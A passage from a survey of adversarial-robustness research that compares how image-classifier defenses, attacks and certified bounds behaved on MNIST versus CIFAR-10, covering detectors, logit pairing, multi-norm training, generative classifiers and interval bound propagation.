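Three more methods failed on MNIST, and two of them used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much real images vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial examples make unusually heavy use of the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the blank borders around the digits. Border pixels are almost always 0 in real images, so the last patterns consist mostly of border pixels, and any attack that changes those pixels stands out.

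The difference did not appear on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, an informed attacker could avoid detection by leaving the last patterns unchanged. The defense had looked promising because of a peculiarity of MNIST, and it failed because its designers had tested it against weak attacks.

Bhagoji and colleagues defended networks by reducing MNIST images to their first principal components. With 25 components, a simple network was nearly three times as hard to fool as the same network with all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defense was more accurate and harder to fool than either; the defense looked strong because its baseline was weak.

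The third method used a statistical test to decide whether a whole set of images was adversarial. The test failed to distinguish 100 adversarial digits from 100 real ones, even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

**Kernel density.** Feinman and colleagues proposed the detector that best fits the idea of a misleading dataset. It compares an image with the training images of the class that the network predicts, using the outputs $h$ of the network's last hidden layer:

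$$K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$X_t$ is the set of training images in the predicted class, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. A low $K$ means the image looks unlike the training images in its predicted class, so the detector rejects it.

To evade this detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner started from an ordinary adversarial digit and adjusted it until its $K$ was at least as high as that of the median training digit. This always worked, but the changes were nearly twice as large as before, and people could begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10 they didn't need this adjustment. In 80% of cases, the adversarial photograph already had a higher $K$ than the original, so it looked more typical of the wrong class than the original did of the right one. Carlini and Wagner suggested that the detector works much like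 a comparison with the nearest training images, an approach that earlier work had found effective on MNIST.

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. It rejects an image if the network's predictions vary too much over about 30 runs. Against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, the detector caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs.

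The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples in the first attempt to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then took several random versions of the network and searched for a single change that fooled them all. That attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed changes 1.8 times as large as before on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10, where they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken. It is hard to count as a defense that worked only on MNIST, because it clearly helped there and, in relative terms, helped even more on the photographs in CIFAR-10.

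### Feature squeezing and thermometer encoding

The rounding that Chen and colleagues tested on photographs came from *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which combined it with a median filter that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The paper's detector runs the classifier on the original image and on the squeezed versions, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much.

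Rounding each pixel to black or white raised average accuracy on MNIST from 13% to 63% against a range of attacks that ignored the defense. It stopped every example from the strongest L-infinity attack and none from the strongest L0 attack, as expected, since a pixel that flips from black to white is still white after rounding. The median filter did better on photographs, raising accuracy from 2% to 77% on CIFAR-10 and from 3% to 68% on ImageNet. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the detector was right 98.8% of the time on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini–Wagner attacks.

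He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked each part of feature squeezing separately. They ran the usual search from many random starting points and checked after each step whether the current image still fooled the classifier once squeezed. The median filter was useless against an informed attacker on both datasets, and a large one made MNIST digits easier to attack. Rounding to two levels did not protect any digit either, but attacks needed changes 2.8 times as large. He and colleagues found that the combined detector was not much stronger than rounding alone. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) evaded the detector by running existing attacks at stronger settings, with little visible distortion.

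Rounding had a real effect on MNIST, but tests by Chen et al. with fixed L-infinity budgets indicate that it gave photographs little protection. He et al. may have overstated its value, because they checked the squeezed image but did not use gradients to find ways around the rounding.

Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues (2018), replaces each pixel value with a list of ones and zeros that records which of many cut-offs the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Unlike a single cut-off, this preserves most of an attack on MNIST, because a change of 0.3 flips about three of the ten entries. Buckman and colleagues hoped the encoding would break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

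On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, thermometer encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 50% alone and 80% with adversarial training. But adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered the 80% to 67%, another sign of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding did better than 30%, perhaps because the encoded network had trained against a weaker attack.

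Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense only on the hardest dataset for which robustness was claimed, so they didn't test thermometer encoding on MNIST. Their CIFAR-10 results show that a weak attack had made the encoding look more robust than it was, but not whether the encoding helped on MNIST.

### Did the defenses cost attackers more on MNIST?

Several of these studies measured how long a change the attacker needed before and after adding the defense. The table gives average L2 lengths, with the ratio in brackets:

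| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1.76 → 2.2 (1.3×) | 0.33 → 0.60 (1.8×) |
| MagNet | 1.64 → 2.25 (1.4×) | 0.30 → 0.45 (1.5×) |
| APE-GAN | 2.04 → 2.17 (1.1×) | 0.43 → 0.72 (1.7×) |
| Training noise and capped signals | 2.04 → 2.58 (1.3×) | 0.56 → 0.67 (1.2×) |
| Eleventh class | 2.05 → 2.26 (1.1×) | Less than 1.05× |
| Kernel density | 2.05 → 3.81 (1.9×) | No use |
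| Dropout | 2.05 → 3.68 (1.8×) | About 1.1 with the defense (5×) |
| Rounding, to two levels on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10 | 1.38 → 3.86 (2.8×) | 0.21 → 0.95 (4.4×) |

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and concluded that most defenses that made attacks harder on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10. That is true of the absolute increase in the length of the perturbation an attacker needed, but five of these eight defenses increased it by a larger proportion on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

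The two readings differ because undefended photograph classifiers are so fragile. A length of 3.86 spread over the 784 pixels of a digit is a typical change of 35 levels out of 255. A length of 0.95 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is a change of about 4 levels, which nobody would see. A defense can therefore force attacks on photographs to make changes four or five times as large, and those changes can still be invisible.

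Even on MNIST, researchers disagreed about how much the larger changes mattered. He et al. described distortions averaging 3.86 as "still very small", while Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice them at 3.81. Kernel density is the only defense in the table that fails on CIFAR-10 by either reading. The case for grouping rounding with it depends on the fixed-budget tests.

### Logit pairing

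To tell a misleading dataset from a weak attack, one has to vary the dataset and the attack separately. Researchers did this most thoroughly for logit pairing, a group of training methods that act on a network's scores, also called logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the scores $f(x)$ for a clean image and the scores for its adversarial version $\tilde x$:

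$$\text{loss}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\|_2^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of images in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kannan et al. also tried clean logit pairing, which trains a model to give similar scores (logits) to two random clean images, usually from different classes. They meant it as a control experiment and were surprised that it seemed to work. That led them to an even simpler method, logit squeezing, which penalises large scores. Neither method needs adversarial examples, so both take much less computation than adversarial training.

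On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Kannan and colleagues reported 96.4% robust accuracy for adversarial logit pairing, 93.2% for adversarial training and 86.4% for logit squeezing. On ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retested all three methods. Their default PGD attack on MNIST took 40 steps of 0.01 from one starting point, as Kannan and colleagues' had. Their strongest took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the strongest attack took 400 steps from each of 100 starting points, with a budget of 16/255. Each cell shows accuracy under the default attack, then under the strongest:

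| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% / 4.1% | 2.8% / 0.0% | 12.2% / 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% / 5.0% | 27.0% / 1.7% | 12.8% / 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, without adversarial training | 96.0% / 88.9% | 23.6% / 10.7% | 17.2% / 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% / 88.0% | 16.0% / 6.7% | 25.5% / 16.3% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing failed on MNIST, so their apparent robustness came from weak attacks. Both methods made the loss bumpy around each digit, and attacks that took small steps from a single starting point got stuck. For some digits, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example. An attack that estimates slopes from random samples instead of using the network's gradients also got stuck, leaving the two methods with 45% and 54% accuracy, so avoiding gradients was not enough to reveal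 the masking.

Adversarial logit pairing without adversarial training withstood an attack with 10,000 restarts on MNIST as well as adversarial training did, but on Tiny ImageNet its accuracy fell to 0.8%, while adversarial training kept 16.3%. Comparing the two methods only on MNIST, even with an excellent attack, would have made them look equally good. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial logit pairing came out slightly ahead. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether its advantage over adversarial training was real robustness or just a bumpier loss surface.

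Kannan and colleagues' ImageNet claim failed for yet another reason: their attacks were weak, taking at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used a stronger attack to reduce the accuracy of one of the ImageNet models to 0.6%. A harder dataset had not made up for the weak attacks, though it might have been enough to expose the failure of clean logit pairing. That defense appeared to work on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, where Kannan and colleagues tested it. On CIFAR-10, even the default attack reduced its accuracy to 2.8%, although that test allowed twice the usual budget.

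## Was the robust MNIST model robust to other kinds of change?

The adversarially trained MNIST network resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel but few other kinds of change. On half of the test digits, an attacker could fool it by changing four pixels or fewer, and the corresponding figure for an ordinary network was nine. Mądry and colleagues also reported good resistance to L2 changes, but they measured it with PGD, which follows gradients, and the network's thresholding filters prevent such attacks from finding the weakness. Later attempts to train one MNIST network against three norms at once reached robust accuracies of about 50% to 65%. A classifier built on a different principle was harder to fool in some norms, but it did not work on photographs.

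### The L2 claim

Mądry and colleagues trained their network only against L-infinity changes, then attacked it with a version of PGD that limits the L2 norm. They reported that accuracy was still quite good at an L2 budget of 4.5, which is enough to flip 20 pixels completely. Some digits altered by that much could have confused a person. If the measurement was right, training against one kind of change had also protected the network against another.

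Schott and colleagues attacked the same network with ten L2 methods. These are some of their results:

| Attack | Median L2 change needed | Accuracy left at a budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, another gradient attack | 9.0 | 91% |
| PGD | 4.8 | 88% |
| Transfer from other models | 3.7 | 94% |
| Pointwise Attack (decision-based) | 1.9 | 71% |
| Boundary Attack (decision-based) | 1.4 | 37% |
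| Best attack on each digit | 1.4 | 35% |

On the robust network, the Boundary Attack needed less than a third of the change that PGD needed, even though it uses only the predicted labels. On an ordinary network, the two attacks were about equally good, with median changes of 1.2 and 1.1. The large gap on the robust network is a sign of gradient masking in this norm.

Schott and colleagues concluded that L2 adversarial examples for the robust network were as small as for undefended ones. This slightly overstates the result, since at a budget of 1.5 the robust network kept 35% accuracy and the ordinary one 8%. But the advantage was nearly gone at a budget of 2. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network by the same method and found 11.3% accuracy at that budget, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network. Testing with PGD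 alone would have put their network's accuracy at 78.1%.

### A few changed pixels

The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues designed, tries to change as few pixels as possible. It turns random pixels black or white until the network gets the digit wrong. Then it goes through the changed pixels one by one and restores each to its original value if the network still gets the digit wrong. It stops when it can't restore any more.

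This attack needed to change a median of four pixels to fool the robust network. When it could change up to 12 pixels, the robust network's accuracy was 0%, while an ordinary network's was 19%. The robust network was also easier to fool by setting pixels to black or white at random, which took a median of 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the ordinary network. Adversarial training had therefore made the network more vulnerable to this kind of change.

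Sharma and Chen had found a related weakness a year earlier, without using the robust network's weights. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack:

$$\min_{x'}\ c\,f(x',t)+\beta\,\|x'-x\|_1+\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

The term $f$ is small when the network scores the wrong label $t$ above all others by a chosen margin, called the confidence. A squared penalty alone favours many small changes, because halving a change quarters its penalty. An L1 penalty does not favour small changes in this way. It reduces the least useful changes to zero, leaving larger changes on fewer pixels.

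Sharma and Chen made adversarial examples that fooled three ordinary networks at once, then tried them on the robust one. The table shows results for 1,000 digits when any wrong label counted as a success. The sizes are averages over the successful examples.

| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
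| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

EAD with confidence 30 fooled the network on nearly every digit, with an average L2 change below 4.5. So there was good evidence against the L2 claim by October 2017.

Sharma and Chen described the visual distortion as minimal, but they based this on sample images and did not test it on people. An L1 change of 34 amounts to 34 flipped pixels, which is hard to miss on a small digit. Their comparison with PGD is more convincing. At the same L-infinity size of 0.8, PGD left obvious noise everywhere and changed the image about 14 times as much in total as EAD did at its lowest confidence, a difference the L-infinity norm does not capture. A larger L-infinity budget could not have covered attacks like these either, because flipping a single pixel takes a budget of 1 and robustness is impossible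 at 0.5 or above.

### Rotations and shifts

People can read slightly tilted digits, and the robust network also classified them accurately when there was no attack. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the test digits by 20° and found an error rate below 5%. An iterated FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 on the rotated digits reduced accuracy to 65%. Flipping five random pixels per image as well reduced it to below 50%.

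The drop to 65% is much larger than the two effects added together, since rotation alone caused a drop of less than 5% and the attack alone a drop of about 10%. An ordinary network with thresholded inputs did just as badly. One possible reason is that rotating an image usually blends neighbouring pixels, which creates more grey pixels for the attacker to push across the threshold. This is only a guess, because Tramèr and colleagues didn't say how they rotated the digits.

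Rotations and shifts alone could also defeat the network if the attacker chose them separately for each digit. Tramèr and Boneh tried all combinations of rotations up to 30° and shifts up to three pixels. Their network trained at ε = 0.3 had 91.4% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but about 0.2% under this search. A network trained on rotated and shifted digits had 94.6% accuracy under the search and 0% under L-infinity attacks.

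A network trained on each kind of change separately had 83.8% accuracy against an attacker who could use either kind but not both. Accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker could combine them, for example by using half of the allowed rotation and half of the pixel budget.

### Why gradient attacks missed the weakness

Tramèr and Boneh traced the gradient masking to the thresholding filters in the first layer. In the challenge's secret network, the three active filters were approximately

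$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(1.34(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.86(x-0.7))$$

If an attacker turns a black pixel fully white, the second filter's output jumps from 0 to 0.94.

An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.3 leaves most pixels either below 0.3 or above 0.7, so it almost never switches a filter on or off. Within those ranges the loss is nearly flat but smooth, and PGD can follow the slight slope. This fits the results of the challenge, where PGD did nearly as well as any other attack.

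An L2 attacker, by contrast, can change each pixel by only 0.07 if it spreads a budget of 2 evenly over all 784, and the filters remove all of that change. To do any damage, the attacker has to concentrate the budget on a few pixels, for example by flipping four of them completely. But the loss is flat at first and then rises suddenly, so the gradient at a black pixel is almost zero and doesn't help the attacker choose which four to flip.

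Decision-based attacks avoid this problem because they start beyond the step and work back towards the original image. For two sample digits, Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss along the direction PGD had taken and along the successful direction found by a decision-based attack. The loss had sharp steps, and the two directions were at right angles.

Another group had suggested that PGD failed because adversarial training makes gradients very small. Tramèr and Boneh objected that this would not explain why PGD works so well on the same network in the L-infinity norm. Their own account explains both PGD's failure and its success in the L-infinity norm.

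This explains why PGD missed the weakness, but not why the network was so weak. Part of the reason must be that its training never included flipped pixels. The filters may also have contributed, because each active filter takes input from a single pixel. A filter that averages over a patch would blur an isolated flipped pixel into its surroundings.

### The same training on photographs

If thresholding causes the masking, networks that don't threshold shouldn't show it. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks against L-infinity changes on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, then attacked both in the other norms. The table shows the networks' accuracy under a gradient attack and under a decision-based attack.

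| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | PGD | 68.8% | 59.0% |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 18.2% | 65.5% |
| L1 | PGD | 61.8% | 16.5% |
| L1 | Pointwise Attack | 5.3% | 49.6% |

The L2 budgets were 2 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and the L1 budgets were 10 on MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, PGD was the stronger attack in both norms, as expected. Like the MNIST network, the CIFAR-10 network was fragile to L1 changes, but PGD exposed this immediately.

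On photographs, some of the robustness carried over from one norm to another. The CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes kept 57.3% accuracy under all the L2 attacks together, close to the 61.6% of a network trained against L2 changes. On MNIST the corresponding figures were 13.6% and 69.2%. The budgets don't seem to explain the contrast, because in each case the L2 budget was roughly a quarter to a third of the longest L2 change that the L-infinity budget allows. Someone who had worked only with photographs might reasonably have expected L-infinity training to help against L2 attacks on MNIST too.

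### Was the network at fault?

Schott and colleagues wrote that the defense "overfits" on the L-infinity norm. Tramèr and Boneh called this description somewhat unfair, because the network does exactly what it was trained to do. They also proved that a classifier sometimes cannot resist one kind of change without being vulnerable to another.

Their example has two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each image has one strong feature $x_0$, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features, which are noisy and only slightly related to it:

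$$x_i \sim \mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

Here α is a constant. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can move the average of every weak feature from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, so they all point to the wrong class. When $d$ is large, this budget is too small to affect $x_0$ much. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse $x_0$ but can't shift all the weak features, which would take a total change proportional to $\sqrt d$.

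Images from class +1 after the L-infinity attack have the same distribution as images from class −1 after the L1 attack. In both, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. Any classifier that labels more of one kind correctly must therefore label fewer of the other correctly. Its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, and it could do as well by giving every image the same label.

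Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with rotations and shifts. They caution that their artificial data are much simpler than real images, so the proof does not establish that such a conflict exists on MNIST. People can read most digits after four pixels are flipped or after faint noise is added everywhere.

Tramèr and Boneh have the stronger argument about overfitting, since a defense should be judged only against its stated threat model. But Mądry and colleagues reported the L2 result themselves, and it was wrong because they had relied on PGD.

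### Training against several norms at once

An obvious response is to train on the missing attacks too. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training digit in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. They trained one network on all three altered versions of each digit and another on only the version with the highest loss.

Maini and colleagues thought that these separate attacks were too narrow, because each one explores only its own set of allowed changes. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single attack that can switch norms at every step. From the current change $\delta^t$, it tries one step in each norm $p$:

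$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big)$$

Here $v_p$ is the step that raises the loss fastest for its size in the $\ell_p$ norm, and $\Pi_p$ projects the result back into that norm's budget. MSD keeps whichever of the three results has the highest loss and takes the next step from there.

All the MNIST networks below had the same architecture as the 2017 challenge network. In the last column, a digit counts as correct only if every attack in every norm failed.

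| Training | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 2 | L1, 10 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| All three attacks | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Worst of the three attacks | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |
| MSD, similar tests | 75.9% | 67.9% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| MSD, stronger tests | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

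The last two rows describe the same network. For the lower figures, Maini and colleagues used more kinds of attack and restarted most of them ten times. Tramèr and Boneh's two networks were never tested with these stronger attacks, so their true accuracies may well be lower than the table suggests. When Maini and colleagues trained their own versions with the same two methods and tested them fully, the accuracies were 34.9% and 42.1%.

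A network that matched the best specialist in every norm could have reached 71.8%. Thresholding partly explains the shortfall. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms again learned to threshold, which protected them against L-infinity attacks but made the gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks used in training look weaker than they were. Maini and colleagues also linked thresholding filters to failure under decision-based attacks. Their MSD network had fewer of these filters and did better.

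The network trained only on L2 attacks did not learn thresholding, apparently by luck. Under the L2 version of PGD, it kept 74.7% accuracy, while the network trained only on L-infinity changes, which did learn thresholding, kept 78.1%. The thresholding network thus scored higher on what L2 training rewards, although it was actually far less robust. If L2 training had found thresholding too, it would have produced a worse network with a better score. Mądry and colleagues had hoped that training against a strong gradient attack would produce real robustness, and these networks are a counterexample.

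Resisting several kinds of change at once reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-10's photographs than on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity changes of 4/255 and L1 changes of about 7.8. Their best network reached 61.1% accuracy against both, five points below the level implied by networks trained against one norm each. The gap on MNIST was 19 points. The comparison is loose, because the CIFAR-10 network had to resist two norms and the MNIST network three, but it led them to argue that MNIST remains a useful benchmark. Maini and colleagues later trained a CIFAR-10 network against all three norms and reached 47.0%, with budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

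### One generative model per digit

Schott and colleagues tried to make a classifier robust through its design, without adversarial training. An ordinary network learns only which features separate the classes, so it can confidently classify an image that looks like nothing. Starting from random noise, they produced unrecognisable images that the adversarially trained network labelled as a given digit with over 90% confidence. They wanted a classifier that checks whether an image looks like the digit it predicts.

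Their model, analysis by synthesis (ABS), contains ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Each includes a generator $G_c$, which learns to turn a list of eight numbers $z$ into drawings of its digit. To classify an image $x$, ABS searches for the best drawing that each generator can make of it:

$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}-\text{penalty}(z)\right]$$

The penalty discourages unusual values of $z$, and σ sets how closely a drawing has to match. For each digit, ABS tries 8,000 random values of $z$ and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. It then predicts the digit with the highest score. If no drawing fits well, the model gives all ten digits similar probabilities.

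Defense-GAN passed its generator's reconstruction of the image to an ordinary classifier, which an attacker could still fool. ABS instead chooses the label directly, based on how well its model of each digit fits the image.

This makes it possible to see why small changes should have little effect. Suppose the best drawing of the correct digit is at distance $d_y$ from the image, and the best drawing of any other digit is at distance $d_c$. A change of length ε can alter each distance by at most ε. Ignoring the penalty, the prediction therefore can't change unless

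$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{d_c-d_y}{2}$$

With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed L2 distance of 0.69. The guarantee assumes that the search always finds the best drawing, which they considered nearly true in practice but could not prove.

ABS was tested in two versions, one of which, Binary ABS, also thresholds its input. Each cell in the table below gives the median size of the change needed to fool the classifier, followed by the classifier's accuracy against changes no larger than the limit in the heading.

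| Classifier | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 / 0% | 1.1 / 8% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network, thresholded | 0.34 / 64% | 0.9 / 3% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest training image | 0.19 / 22% | 1.5 / 53% | 10 / 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.34 / 88% | 1.4 / 35% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 0.23 / 8% | 2.3 / 80% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 / 77% | 1.3 / 39% | 36 / 82% |

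Both versions classified 99.0% of clean digits correctly. The very simple method of copying the label of the nearest training image withstood slightly larger L2 changes than the adversarially trained network, but it classified only 96.9% of clean digits correctly.

Schott and colleagues reported the best robustness so far in all three norms, but they needed two models to do it. ABS almost always failed at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and Binary ABS did poorly in the L2 norm.

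Thresholding probably explains the L2 result. An L2 budget of 1.5 normally lets an attacker flip two pixels completely. If the classifier rounds at 0.5, the attacker only has to move a black pixel halfway, and the rounding turns it white. Moving a pixel halfway adds a quarter as much squared distance as flipping it completely, so the same budget now flips nine pixels. The ordinary network also became easier to fool in the L2 norm when Schott and colleagues thresholded its inputs.

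### The choice of 0.3

In the L-infinity column, the adversarially trained network has the higher accuracy and Binary ABS the higher median. Schott and colleagues called the network's lead an artefact of the cut-off. The network's accuracy drops steeply just above 0.3, and at the slightly larger budget of 0.35 Binary ABS would have been far ahead. "Artefact" is too strong if 0.3 is the agreed threat model, but nothing about handwritten digits makes 0.3 special.

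Training the network at a larger budget did not solve the problem. Sharma and Chen repeated the adversarial training at budgets from 0.1 to 1. At 0.3 the network had 91.1% accuracy under the attack it was trained on. At 0.4 its accuracy was 11.35%, even on clean digits, which is what it would get by labelling every test digit a 1. They attributed this to the visible distortion at such budgets. But Binary ABS withstood every attack tried at 0.4 on more than half of the digits, so the task was still possible and the fault lay in the training.

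### How strong is the evidence for ABS?

ABS makes gradients hard to compute because every prediction involves a search. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give their model an unfair advantage, so they ran decision-based attacks, transfer attacks and gradient attacks that estimated the gradients numerically. They also designed an attack for ABS that repeatedly blends the image with the best drawing of the most likely wrong digit. This attack needed a median L2 change of 2.7, more than the 2.4 needed by the strongest general attack.

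This was an unusually thorough test for a new defense, though all the figures are upper bounds. Maini and colleagues later compared ABS with their own networks, but they copied the published accuracies instead of attacking ABS again. They noted that the original tests had used no restarts, and that restarts had lowered the accuracy of their own networks by 5 to 10 points.

Schott and colleagues also judged a small random sample of the adversarial examples by eye. Many of those for ABS looked like something between two digits, so a person might hesitate over them too. In those for the adversarially trained network, the changes were easy to see but made little sense as handwriting.

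### Generative classifiers on photographs

ABS performed poorly on photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly, and Schott and colleagues reported no robustness results for that dataset. They noted that using a separate generator for every class is impractical when there are many classes, and hoped better generative models would help.

The distance formula suggests a more basic problem with applying this method to photographs. Eight numbers are enough to draw a handwritten digit quite accurately, so the right generator fits much better than the other nine. But a photograph of a cat might also contain a sofa, a shadow and a patch of carpet. A generator has to reproduce all of these to fit well, and they look much the same whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The difference between $d_c$ and $d_y$ is then small compared with the errors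 in both drawings.

Other researchers had similar trouble with classifiers of this type, known as generative classifiers. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, studied a related design on MNIST, but for photographs they used a version of CIFAR-10 reduced to two classes. *Conditional Generative Models are not Robust* describes generative classifiers that were robust on MNIST, but reports that robustness "completely breaks down on CIFAR10". It also shows theoretically that even a nearly perfect generative model is not guaranteed to detect adversarial examples.

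*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2021) notes that researchers had applied generative classifiers only to simple datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that practical systems relied on ordinary classifiers because they were more accurate. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still call it a significant challenge to combine robust classification with high-quality image generation in one model. Their method returns to adversarial training, using it for both the classifier and the generator.

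## Can a model be proved robust on MNIST and still be wrong?

A model can be proved robust on MNIST and still be wrong. Researchers can now prove that a network labels about 94% of the test digits correctly under any attack within the budget ε = 0.3. No future attack within that budget can lower this figure, which is higher than the 2017 challenge network's 88.00% accuracy under the best attack. But the proof assumes that every image within the budget still shows the original digit. Some small changes make most people see a different digit, and a network that provably keeps its answer on such an image is wrong.

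### Proving a bound with intervals

The attacker's budget allows too many images to check one by one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of outputs each unit in the network could produce. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed how to train networks with IBP.

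Suppose the inputs to a layer lie within $r$ of their central values μ, and the layer computes $Wz+b$. The outputs then have centre and radius

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of weights without their minus signs. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

A hypothetical network has two input pixels and two ReLU units. The first unit outputs the score for the correct class, and the second outputs the score for the wrong class.

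| | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Pixel $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Correct score, ReLU($x_1+x_2$) | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Wrong score, ReLU($x_1-x_2$) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |

At ε = 0.1 the correct score is always at least 0.7 and the wrong score at most 0.5, which proves that no attack can succeed. At ε = 0.2 the ranges overlap, so IBP can't determine whether an attack could succeed.

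No attack works at 0.2 either. The correct score leads by $2x_2$, which is at least 0.2, when both units are active, and by more when the second unit is at zero. IBP can't prove this because it calculates the lowest correct score with $x_1$ at 0.4 and the highest wrong score with $x_1$ at 0.8, although a pixel can have only one value at a time. A failed proof, like a failed attack, therefore doesn't settle whether a network is robust.

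These errors grow from layer to layer, so IBP usually proves very little about an ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues avoided this by training networks whose ranges stay narrow. Part of their training loss uses the worst scores IBP allows, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top. They started training with ε = 0 and raised it slowly. For the resulting MNIST network at ε = 0.3, IBP alone was enough to prove that the error rate under attack was at most 8.21%. A much slower solver lowered that bound only to 8.05%.

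### Why the first proofs were about digits

An exact solver avoids the slack in IBP by treating each ReLU as two cases, on and off. If a unit's range lies entirely above or below zero, only one case is possible. If the range includes zero, as for the second unit at ε = 0.2, the solver may have to check both. With $n$ such units, it may face up to $2^n$ combinations, so early solvers could handle only very small networks, which were enough to do well on MNIST.

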